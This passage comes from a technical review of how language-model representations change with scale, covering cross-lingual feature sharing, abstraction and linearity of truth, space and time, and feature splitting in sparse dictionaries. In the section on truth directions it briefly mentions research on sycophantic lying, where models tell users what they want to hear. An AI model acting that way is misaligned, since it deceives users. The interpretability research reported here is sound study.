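By some measures, larger models do share more features across languages. *ATLAS* (2025), a study of how multilingual training scales, found that training on one language improved performance in another more in larger models, although the increase was modest for pairs that already helped each other. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) also found better transfer between languages in the larger models of every family it tested, although the gains diminished at the largest sizes.

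Other results show less improvement. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) found that within Gemma 3, transfer improved with size much more slowly than accuracy did, partly because small models already transferred fairly well. Four models of 1 to 4 billion parameters kept 50 to 80 per cent of their source-language accuracy in another language. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) compared four Qwen 3.5 models on agent tasks, which require a model to search for information and act on it. English scores exceeded the average of ten other languages by 8.1 percentage points in the smallest model and 12.7 in the largest, although scores in the other languages also rose.

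In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) measured accuracy and consistency separately. They tested three sizes of Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and three of Qwen 2.5 (3, 7 and 32 billion) on multiple-choice questions in up to 122 languages. By their measure, a model is consistent if it ranks the answer options in the same order in every language. Larger models were more accurate, but their consistency and transfer between languages improved little in comparison.

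Even transfer scores are an imperfect measure of sharing. Lim and colleagues define positive transfer from one language to another as the share of questions a model answers correctly in the first language that it also answers correctly in the second. For Qwen 2.5 3B, this averaged 0.60 on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test. But if success in one language were unrelated to success in another, transfer would equal accuracy in the second language, which averaged 0.52. A more accurate model would therefore get a higher transfer score even if it shared no more across languages. Questions that are easy in every language inflate the score further.

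Larger models may share more features across languages even if their consistency improves only weakly, because the overlap is highest in the middle layers and a model can still make mistakes in the language-specific layers that follow. But the weak gains are evidence against the idea that larger models are better in many languages mainly because they process all of them in the same way.

### Sharing in very small models

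Harrasse and colleagues trained models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The share of English ranged from 20 to 90 per cent, and the other four languages divided the rest equally. The larger models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and the smaller ones had 4 layers and about 69 million. Training their own models avoided a major uncertainty in studying commercial ones, whose language mix is often unknown.

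For each feature in their dictionaries, the researchers measured how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f),$$

where $p_l(f)$ is the proportion of the texts activating feature $f$ that are in language $l$. A feature that is active in only one language scores 0. One that is equally active in two languages scores 0.43, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1.

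In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower towards the end. This pattern appeared in every language mix and in Llama 3.2 1B. A model can therefore develop a shared middle region without billions of parameters or a particular share of English in its training data.

The pattern did not appear in the 4-layer model, where all layers had similar scores. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern requires a minimum model size. Depth is another possible reason, since four layers leave little room for separate stages of reading, shared processing and writing. The training data also differed, because the 4-layer models learned from translated simple stories and the 12-layer models from web text.

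Despite this sharing, even models trained on balanced data performed better in English. Fine-tuning a model on Arabic, Chinese or German caused the largest changes in the late layers, which turn shared representations into words of one language. The tokeniser also often broke Arabic words into small fragments, which layers up to the third had to reassemble. A larger model might improve in Arabic by handling these steps better, without sharing more features across languages.

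### Sharing that grows during training

A change inside one model during training can't be due to its parameter count. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) followed the one-billion-parameter version of BLOOM through several checkpoints. They used a crosscoder, a feature dictionary that learns one set of features for several checkpoints, so they could follow the same feature from one checkpoint to the next. This avoids the problem of separate dictionaries in the Haiku comparison.

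For each language, Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much switching off each feature would harm subject–verb agreement, and kept the ten most important features. They counted how many of these features the languages shared. After 6 billion training tokens, the overlap was moderate. It dipped slightly for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese at 55 billion tokens and was clearly higher at 341 billion. Accuracy was about the same at the last two checkpoints, so sharing increased between them without improving performance on this task.

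Early in training, the model's main-verb detector worked only in English, and most features shared across languages detected punctuation. Later shared features included a relative-pronoun detector that covered English *who*, French and Spanish *que* and their Arabic counterpart. At the end of training, Hindi and Arabic still shared fewer features with the other languages, and Hindi mostly shared low-level features for punctuation and brackets. Bayazit and colleagues suggest the overlap is lower because both languages have more complex agreement rules. In Hindi, for example, the verb sometimes agrees with the object.

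These counts come from a single middle layer and ten features per language, so small movements such as the dip at 55 billion tokens may mean little. But a different method supports the overall rise. Gidi and colleagues measured the similarity of attention heads in the 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model at eight checkpoints, between 1,000 and 300,000 training steps, and found that it tended to increase.

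More training text can make models' representations of different languages more similar, even when each model learns only one language. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that were each trained on 5 to 1,000 megabytes of text in a single language. It used centred kernel alignment, which is high if two models arrange the same sentences in a similar way relative to each other. The similarity between languages rose steadily with the amount of text. Models with no parameters in common can't share features in the sense of the Haiku study, so some of the similarity must come from what the texts describe.

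### Do models "think in English"?

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that representations of translations converge in the middle layers and separate again near the output. Researchers dispute whether the shared region is neutral between languages or essentially English.

Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's final unembedding step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. Harrasse and colleagues cite two results as evidence that models favor English internally. Wendler and colleagues (2024) found that intermediate layers predict English tokens before tokens of the target language, and Schut and colleagues (2025) found a bias towards English-like representations whatever the input language. Lindsey and colleagues interpret Wendler's result as an intermediate position,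 in which representations are multilingual but closest to English.

They also think Haiku's middle layers use genuinely multilingual features, with English as the default output. The multilingual features for largeness directly promote the English words "large" and "big", while words in other languages depend more on features specific to the output language. The English quotation mark promotes the English answer mainly by suppressing features that would otherwise suppress it.

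Gemma 3 4B may have a similar default. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) patched activations from four kinds of donor run into the last token of a translation prompt and scored the output against the correct English translation. At layers 15 and 16, all four donors raised the score together. The donor with matching content raised it more than the others only at layer 17, which suggests that the model turned towards English before it determined the content of the translation.

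The controlled models developed a shared region even without English in their training data. When Harrasse and colleagues trained on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, the score still peaked in the middle, at layers 5 and 6. Increasing the share of English raised the overlap between other languages' language-specific features and the English ones from 77 to 84 per cent.

Lim and colleagues used the logit lens on models of different sizes to compare, at each layer, the probability of answers in the question's language with that of the same answers in English. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, the English answers were more probable in the middle layers. In the largest model of each family, answers in the question's language became more probable than the English ones well before the output, from layer 22 in Gemma 2 27B and layer 40 in Qwen 2.5 32B. Lim and colleagues conclude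 that larger models move away from the shared space and into the separate spaces of individual languages.

This result and the Haiku result could both be true despite their apparent conflict, because they measure different things. The logit lens shows which words a state is closest to. A state made up mostly of language-neutral features could still be closest to French words if it also contained a strong signal to answer in French. A larger model could therefore share more features between languages and still select the output language earlier. The Gemma 2 models also differ in training data and distillation between sizes, so their part of the trend may not be due to size.

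On Belebele, languages that Qwen 2.5 3B processed in a less English-like way received less transfer from other languages, with a correlation of −0.5. The correlation was −0.1 in the 7-billion-parameter model and zero in the 32-billion-parameter model. Lim and colleagues suggest that larger models have enough capacity to store and retrieve knowledge in each language separately. On mHellaSwag, a test of common sense in 10 languages, the correlation stayed at about −0.9 or stronger in all three sizes, so this explanation doesn't hold for every benchmark.

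### Size or training

The evidence that training increases sharing across languages is stronger than the evidence that model size does. Sharing increased during the training of two BLOOM models, whose size stayed fixed, and researchers can also increase it by training models to represent translations more similarly. Models with 178 million parameters develop a shared middle region, so sharing doesn't require a large model. The evidence for a separate effect of size is limited to the two Anthropic models and some of the model families that Gidi and colleagues tested, where sharing increased with size.

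Larger models usually reach a lower pre-training loss, so Haiku might share more features across languages than the smaller model only because it learned more from its training data. One could test this by training several sizes on the same multilingual text and comparing checkpoints with equal loss, using a common dictionary like the one Bayazit and colleagues built. If the larger model still shared more, size would affect sharing in some way other than by lowering loss.

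Languages with different scripts would be the most informative to include. Haiku gained most over the smaller model on these languages, and BLOOM's one-billion-parameter model still shared little for Hindi and Arabic after training on 341 billion tokens.

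## Do larger models represent concepts more abstractly and more linearly?

Researchers often test abstractness and linearity together, but a representation can have either property without the other. A representation is abstract to the extent that it stays the same in different contexts. It is linear if the concept lies along one direction in the activations, so that a probe can read it with a weighted sum. A model might separate true from false statements about cities along one direction and true from false statements about animals along another, which would be linear but not abstract. It might also arrange the days of the week in the same circle whatever the text is about, which would be abstract but would not lie along one direction.

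Most of the evidence concerns truth, places and dates in Meta's Llama models, at sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes recover these properties more accurately from the larger models. It is less clear that the larger models represent them differently, because they have also learned more facts, and a probe cannot recover a town's location from a model that never learned it.

### The abstraction score

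Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, define a score that covers both claims. Suppose a network processes pictures of red and blue squares and circles. Let $u_{red}$ be the average activation vector for red squares minus the average for red circles, and let $u_{blue}$ be the same difference for blue shapes. The abstraction score for shape is the cosine of the angle between them:

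$$\alpha = \frac{u_{red}\cdot u_{blue}}{\|u_{red}\|\,\|u_{blue}\|}.$$

At a score of 1, the same direction separates squares from circles in both colours. At 0, the direction that separates them among red shapes is perpendicular to the one for blue shapes. Below 0, the direction towards "square" among red shapes points partly towards "circle" among blue ones. In a language model, the concept might be truth, and the two contexts might be plain and negated sentences.

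For example, if $u_{red} = (2, 0)$ and $u_{blue} = (1.6, 1.2)$, both vectors have length 2 and their dot product is 3.2, so the score is 3.2/4, or 0.8.

The score predicts how well a probe from one context will work in the other. If a researcher uses $u_{red}$ as a probe and moves its cut-off to the midpoint between the two blue classes, its error on blue shapes is approximately

$$P_{error} \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\|u_{blue}\|}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right),$$

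where $\sigma$ is the spread of the blue activations along the probe's direction and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a spread of 0.5, the example gives an error of 5.5 per cent. A score of 1 would give 2.3 per cent, and a score of 0 would give 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. At −0.4 the error would be 79 per cent, because the probe would mostly give the wrong answer. In tests on several kinds of truth, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that a similar cosine between probes predicted transfer almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.98.

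The formula also shows that a larger model can transfer better without representing concepts more abstractly. If squares and circles lie twice as far apart in the larger model relative to the spread, the error falls from 5.5 to below 0.1 per cent while the score stays at 0.8. Most comparisons between model sizes report transfer accuracy, which depends on both separation and abstraction.

### When training produces abstraction

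Yang and colleagues also ask what determines the score, using a simplified network with only linear units that they can solve exactly. They split the average activations into a part that depends on shape, a part that depends on colour and a part that depends on the combination, such as red squares and blue circles against the rest. The combination part turns the direction for shape when the colour changes. If $\nu$ is the strength of the combination part divided by the strength of the shape part, then

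$$\alpha = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}.$$

In the example, half the sum of the two vectors is (1.8, 0.6) and half their difference is (0.2, −0.6). The squared lengths are 3.6 and 0.4, so $\nu$ is 1/9 and the score is again 0.8.

At the end of training, a network with one hidden layer reaches

$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}},$$

where $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$ are the same ratio for the inputs and for the targets that the network learns to produce. Abstraction is therefore perfect if either the inputs or the targets have no combination part. If the inputs have a score of 0.60 and the targets 0.92, the network ends at 0.81. Depth brings the last layer closer to the targets, so a network with ten hidden layers would reach 0.91. If the targets were less abstract than the inputs, more depth would lower the score instead.

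So data and depth both affect the score in this theory. Width does not appear in the formula, and the extension to nonlinear networks assumes infinite width, so the theory can't predict the effect of widening a real model. During training, the score can also rise above its final value and then fall back. With very small initial weights, it can stay near 1 for so long that training may stop before it falls.

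Yang and colleagues confirmed the effect of depth in small image networks. They also proved, for two common types of nonlinear unit, that the nonlinear step generally weakens abstraction. They tested this in the language model Gemma 4 E2B using 18 contrasts between languages, such as the difference between English and Spanish words with the same meaning. When they replaced the nonlinear function in the last MLP with one that passes its input through unchanged, the score rose for all 18 contrasts. Probe transfer improved or held steady for 17, with an average gain of about one percentage point. They did not compare language models of different sizes, so their results are a reason to expect more abstraction in deeper models but not direct evidence of it.

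### Truth in three sizes of Llama 2

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested whether a direction for truth stays the same across topics and sentence forms. They wrote simple true and false statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. They then made versions with "not" and joined pairs of statements with "and" or "or". They tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

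Activation patching located the relevant information near the end of each sentence, often at the full stop. Marks and Tegmark plotted those activations along the two directions in which they varied most. The model sizes differed most clearly on the number comparisons. In the 7-billion-parameter model, statements clustered by surface traits, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones, but the direction for "larger than" was the reverse of the direction for "smaller than". In the 70-billion-parameter model, a common direction separated true from false statements for both comparisons. Marks and Tegmark conclude that small models represent surface characteristics, while large ones represent more abstract concepts, which may include truth.

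The plots support the second half of this conclusion better than the first. They show only the two directions of greatest variation, so they could miss a weaker truth direction in the 7-billion model. Patching the activation at the full stop also changed whether the 7-billion model called a statement true or false, so this position carried information about the whole statement. The 70-billion model stored such information there for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish words, so the best token to probe may differ between model sizes.

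Transfer between topics also improved with size. Probes trained on both kinds of number comparison correctly classified more than 95 per cent of the Spanish translations in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. The probes could have been detecting plausibility instead of truth, since models give true sentences a high probability. Marks and Tegmark tested this with negated statements, where the relationship reverses. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at classifying these statements as true or false, so the truth probes detect something more than plausibility.

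To test whether the models use these directions, Marks and Tegmark added them to the activations of false statements about Spanish words and measured how much the model's classification changed. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model treated the false statement as true with the same confidence as a true one. They reported results for the two larger models only. Directions found by logistic regression scored an average of 0.20 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.58 in the 70-billion one, across four truth-related training sets. Directions found by subtracting the average false activation from the average true one scored 0.65 and 0.68. When they tried to shift the classification from true to false instead, the score rose from 0.28 in the smaller model to 0.99 in the larger one with logistic regression, and from 0.80 to 0.97 with subtraction. Most of the apparent effect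 of size therefore depends on how the researchers found the direction.

Plausibility also complicates the causal result. A direction for likely text, found by subtracting averages, scored 0.70 in the false-to-true test on the 13-billion-parameter model, even though it came from text that made no factual claims. Marks and Tegmark suggest this happened because truth and probability are strongly correlated for the Spanish statements.

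### Negation across model sizes

Negation is a demanding test of abstraction because a probe that detects only a close association, such as Paris with France, will work on plain statements but fail on negated ones. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, and counted anything above 0.5 as success.

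| Model | Topics out of six on which transfer succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 6 |

These results depend on what the models learned in training. On one topic, the probes scored 1.0 on the trained Llama 3.1 8B but between 0.50 and 0.58 on a copy with random weights. Model size doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. Llama 3.1 8B matched the larger Llama 2 13B after training on about 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. Within Llama 3.1, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added only one successful topic in the base models and two in the instruction-tuned ones. The threshold for success is also lenient, since an AUROC of 0.51 is enough. An AUROC near 0 counts as failure, even though it shows that the probe picks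 up the relevant information with the sign reversed.

Reversals of this kind occur inside a single model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on plain statements classified them almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4 to 10, the same probes ranked negated statements almost entirely the wrong way round, and they transferred well only in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar sequence in Llama 2 13B, where the directions for plain and negated statements about cities were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned. A smaller model may therefore get only partway through a sequence that a larger one completes. Bao and colleagues probed Llama 2 7B at about layer 12 and Llama 3.1 70B at layer 33, after nearly three times as many layers of processing. That fits the theory that abstraction depends on depth,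 so the total number of parameters may not be the relevant variable.

A model can also contain a direction that works for both plain and negated statements even if a probe trained on one kind fails on the other. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, fitted separate truth directions for plain and negated statements in Qwen2.5 1.5B. The cosine between them, an abstraction score for truth, was −0.415. The direction from plain statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other plain statements and 0.079 on negated ones. But a direction that combined the two scored 0.954 on negated statements.

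If the two directions are equally long, the formula for $\nu$ gives about 2.4, which means the part of the truth signal that reverses with negation is about 2.4 times as strong as the part that stays the same. The presence of both parts fits a 2024 finding by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, whose work Vicidomini builds on, that models represent truth in two dimensions. The smallest Llama 2 might then fail the transfer test because the reversing part dominates, not because it lacks an abstract representation of truth. A larger model would differ in the balance between the two parts. Vicidomini, an independent researcher, ran this test on only one model, so nobody has yet shown that the balance shifts with size.

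The same paper also found that, after the layer where truth is easiest to read, attention and the MLPs push the activations in opposite directions along the truth axis. Vicidomini had attributed the strength of this opposition to scale based on four models, but after measuring ten found that it did not consistently rise or fall with parameter count.

A model's abstract truth direction may not be the one that most affects its output. Ying and colleagues found both general truth directions and directions specific to one kind of truth, such as ethical or logical truth, and the specific ones were more effective for steering. Most of their probes also failed to generalise to sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Post-training moved the representation of sycophantic lying further from those of other kinds of lying, which is another reason to compare base models.

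### Truth directions that shift with context

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared the truth direction for the same statement with and without accompanying evidence, such as a fact check or a retrieved document. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is again an abstraction score. They tested SmolLM3 3B, Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B. In all four models, the directions were almost perpendicular in the early layers and most similar in the middle ones. In the last layers, they stayed similar or moved apart again, depending on the dataset.

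The larger models distinguished relevant from irrelevant context mainly by rotating the truth direction. For political claims, a relevant fact check rotated it 12 to 14 degrees further than unrelated text did in the Llama model, and 18 to 21 degrees further in the Mistral model. In the two smaller models, the difference was never more than about 1 degree and was sometimes negative. These models instead increased the distance between true and false claims. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that a narrow residual stream has less room for separate directions, so changing the distance is easier.

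This result complicates the idea that larger models represent concepts more abstractly. A truth direction that turns when the model is given relevant evidence is less constant across contexts, although the change may help the model use that evidence. The result is also weak evidence about size because the four models come from four different families. The pattern did not hold for legislative texts, where random context often turned the Llama model's direction more than relevant context did.

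### Places and dates

Truth has only two values, so probing for it reveals little about the shape of a representation. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, probed for latitude, longitude and dates instead. They gave Llama 2 and Pythia models news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and creative works, recorded the activations at the last token of each, and fitted a linear regression. They tuned the penalty on large weights by cross-validation, which avoids one of the problems with comparing probes on models of different widths.

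The probes improved with model size in both families. They did much better on Llama than on Pythia, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect the reason is that Llama trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. To test linearity, they compared the linear probes with small neural networks of 256 units. The table gives the $R^2$ of both for the smallest and largest Llama 2 models. The last two columns show the linear probes' error when they left a whole country, state, borough, century, decade or year out of the probes' training data. Random guessing would give an error of 0.5.

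| Dataset | Linear, 7B | Nonlinear, 7B | Linear, 70B | Nonlinear, 70B | Error on left-out block, 7B | Error on left-out block, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.170 | 0.164 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.192 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.204 | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.473 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.133 | 0.119 |
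| Art and entertainment | 0.788 | 0.746 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.158 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.467 | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.264 | 0.200 |

If larger models represented concepts more linearly, nonlinear probes should clearly outperform linear ones in the small model, and by less in the large one. For world places, the nonlinear probe's advantage was 0.016 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.015 in the 70-billion-parameter one. On four of the six datasets, the nonlinear probe did worse than the linear one in the small model. The small model therefore already represented space and time about as linearly as this test can detect.

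The errors on left-out blocks test how abstractly the models represent location. If a model represented only which country a place is in, a linear probe could still produce a good map by, for example, multiplying a "France" feature by the latitude of France and a "Japan" feature by the latitude of Japan. The map would then come from the probe's training labels rather than the model, so the probe should fail on countries left out of its training. Both models' probes did much worse on left-out countries than on those in the training data, but far better than chance. They usually put the places of a left-out country in the right direction relative to other places, but not at the right coordinates.

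The error on left-out countries barely changed with model size (0.170, 0.156 and 0.164 for the three models), so the rise in $R^2$ from 0.881 to 0.911 is poor evidence that larger models have a better world map. The gain for dates was more robust, with the error on left-out years of headlines falling from 0.264 to 0.200. Much of the improvement elsewhere probably comes from larger models knowing more individual facts. The largest relative gain in $R^2$ was for schools, churches and other places in New York City, which are obscure enough that a small model may not have learned where they are.

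Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons that respond to place or date. Fixing one of these neurons at different values in the 7-billion-parameter model changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. Even the smallest Llama 2 model therefore uses some information about time.

Linear spatial structure exists in a smaller model too. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, 2025) gave sentences about the relative positions of objects to the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Linear probes identified relations such as "above" and "left" almost perfectly and matched nonlinear probes. The researchers also tested whether the vectors for "above" and "left" add up to the vector for "diagonally above and left". Over four such combinations, the average cosine similarity between the sum and the diagonal vector was 0.40 in the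 full activation space and 0.99 after they kept only the few dimensions in which the relations varied most.

The second number needs a different baseline. The absolute cosine between two random directions averages 0.5 in three dimensions and about 0.01 in 3,000. Abstraction scores for models of different widths have the same problem, because a wider model has lower chance cosines. Errors in estimating two directions from few examples can also pull their cosine further towards zero.

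### How often the training text states a fact

Some relations between facts are also linear. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested whether one formula can take a model from a subject to the answer, for example from "France" to "Paris". If $s$ is the model's vector for the subject in a middle layer and $o$ is its final vector for the answer, the approximation is

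$$o \approx Ws + b,$$

with the same matrix $W$ and vector $b$ for every country. The researchers estimated both from eight examples of each relation. They then used the formula to edit the subject's vector so that the model would give another subject's answer, and measured how often this worked.

The linear formula's success correlated strongly (0.82) with how often subject and answer appeared together in the training text. A relation was nearly always linear, with a success rate above 90 per cent, once its pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo 7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times in OLMo 1B. In the OLMo models, this held at both early and late checkpoints. The frequency of the pairs also helps to explain why linearity varies so much between relations in the same model. Earlier work cited in the paper found that a linear formula worked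 for more than 80 per cent of countries and their largest cities but for less than 30 per cent of stars and their constellations.

By these numbers, the larger OLMo model needs about a quarter as many examples as the smaller one to form a linear relation. After the same training, a larger model would then have more linear relations because more facts would have passed its lower threshold, but a smaller model could acquire the same relations from more text. Merullo and colleagues warn that three models are too few to establish this effect of size.

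Probing for information that only the prompt contains avoids differences in what the models already know. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probed for the value that a prompt had assigned to the item it asked about. Probes stayed near chance in the Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, but reached similar accuracies, between 0.65 and 0.71, in models with 1 billion or more.

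### Features that do not lie along one direction

Some concepts have a shape that a line can't capture. If a model placed Monday to Sunday at equal intervals along a line, Sunday and Monday would be six steps apart although they are neighbours. Engels and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and the much larger Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months in another. They intervened on these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and showed that the models use them to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

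In an ideal circle, day $k$ has the coordinates $(\cos 2\pi k/7, \sin 2\pi k/7)$, and moving two days forward is a rotation by two sevenths of a turn. A linear probe can read both coordinates, so a good probe score doesn't show that the feature is one-dimensional. The abstraction score can mislead in the opposite way, by making a representation that follows one simple rule look very inconsistent. The step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday both mean "one day later", but the cosine between them is −0.90 because they lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle.

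Other features lie on a line but with uneven spacing. Marks and Tegmark mention that the first-generation LLaMA 13B places one and ten much further apart than fifty and sixty. An apparent curve can also be an artefact. Vicidomini interpreted falsehood as a rotation of the truth direction, but withdrew that interpretation after a simulation with no rotation produced the same pattern.

In these examples, circles occur both in GPT-2 and in models with dozens of times as many parameters, so larger models don't simply replace curved representations with straight ones. A circle also represents weekdays better than a line does. A model that became better at calculating with dates might well have a more regular circle rather than a more linear representation.

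### Representation, readability and knowledge

Greater knowledge is the best supported of the three possible effects of size. It explains why the gains on obscure places are large, why frequency matters in forming linear relations, and part of the advantage of newer models over older ones of similar size. Even models trained on identical text, like the Pythia family, can differ in knowledge because the larger ones retain more of the text.

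Probes may also extract the same information more easily from larger models. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fits a law in which a probe on a model four times as large needs half as many labels to reach the same error. A wider gap between the activations for true and false statements could produce this even if the concept is represented no more abstractly. There is little evidence that larger models represent concepts more linearly, at least above about a billion parameters.

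The evidence that represent, and not just knowledge, changes with size comes from how models represent the truth of statements. Marks and Tegmark chose statements simple enough that all three Llama 2 models should know the facts, yet only the largest used a common truth direction for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. A lack of knowledge therefore probably doesn't explain the difference, though the models' different depths might. Larger models plausibly represent truth more abstractly, but the results for left-out countries are a reason not to assume the same of other concepts. The most direct test would be to compute the abstraction score in several sizes of one model family, using only facts that every model can state correctly.

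## Do larger models divide concepts into finer features?

"Feature splitting" can mean two things, and only the second is a difference between small and large models. In dictionary splitting, researchers train a larger feature dictionary on the same model and find several narrow features where a smaller dictionary had one broad feature. In model splitting, a larger model represents distinctions that a smaller model doesn't.

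Suppose a small dictionary has one feature that is active on the name of any city, and a larger dictionary for the same model has separate features for capitals, ports and holiday resorts. The model may have treated these differently all along, and the small dictionary had too few features to show it. But if a small model is as likely to continue "The ship docked in" with Madrid as with Rotterdam, and a larger model trained on the same text gives Rotterdam a much higher probability, then the larger model has divided the concept of a city. A researcher who used a small dictionary on the small model and a large dictionary on the large one would see one city feature become several in either case.

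### Larger dictionaries for the same model

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described dictionary splitting in a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. The researchers trained dictionaries of increasing size on the model's activations. The dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, an encoding that writes arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

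Of the three base64 features, one responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. Both predicted mostly the same next tokens, but the digit feature gave much less weight to digits. Bricken and colleagues think the tokeniser explains this, because it would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. The third feature responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a distinction the researchers had not expected.

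Features for the word "the" in mathematical writing also split. The broad feature raised the probability of words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the 16,384-feature dictionary, a feature for machine-learning texts raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", while one for abstract algebra did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". Features sometimes merged as well as split from one dictionary to the next, so they did not form a neat tree.

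These effects on the output are evidence that the model itself makes the distinctions. A dictionary is trained only on activations, which can form clusters just because the text does. But this training never uses the model's later computation, so a feature's sensible effect on the next word comes from the model. Bricken and colleagues also trained a dictionary on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Many of that dictionary's features responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest.

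Fine distinctions can improve predictions. Suppose half of all mathematical text is about machine learning and half about algebra, and each field uses its own two nouns equally often after "the". A model that doesn't separate the fields gives each of the four nouns a probability of 1/4, for a loss of $\ln 4$, or 1.39. Separating them raises the probability of the two relevant nouns to 1/2 each and lowers the loss to $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If this situation occurs once in a million tokens, the average loss falls by less than 0.000001, so rare distinctions reduce it very little.

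However, Bricken and colleagues found all these distinctions in a one-layer model. To show that a larger model divides a concept more finely, a researcher therefore has to find a distinction in the larger model and show that the smaller one lacks it.

### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. It trained three dictionaries on the residual stream at the middle layer. Many features in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they were not active on any of 10 million test tokens.

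| Features in dictionary | Dead features | Live features, approximately | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

The number of San Francisco features grew roughly in line with the number of live features, although the model stayed the same. One city is not enough to establish a rule, but it shows that a count of narrow features can depend on the size of the dictionary. Some features in the larger dictionaries were new rather than fragments of broader ones. For example, a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco ones had no counterpart in that part of the smallest dictionary.

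A more systematic test in *Scaling Monosemanticity* used chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. The more often a concept's name appeared in text, the more likely a dictionary was to have a dedicated feature for it. With $N$ live features, the probability passed 50 per cent at a frequency slightly below one in $N$ tokens. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features.

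A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a distinction. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary. A model can also specify something without a dedicated feature. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

Comparing Anthropic's two studies does not establish that Sonnet divides concepts more finely than the one-layer model, because Sonnet's largest dictionary had 256 times as many features as the small model's largest. Some of Sonnet's features are also broad. One responds to many kinds of programming error, including division by zero and misspelt variable names in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in English prose. When the researchers activated it strongly on correct code, Sonnet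 produced an error message. A large model may have both narrower and broader concepts than a small one.

### No single correct dictionary

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would recover an ideal set of narrow features, and that smaller dictionaries summarise this set. If so, dictionary size would affect only the level of detail.

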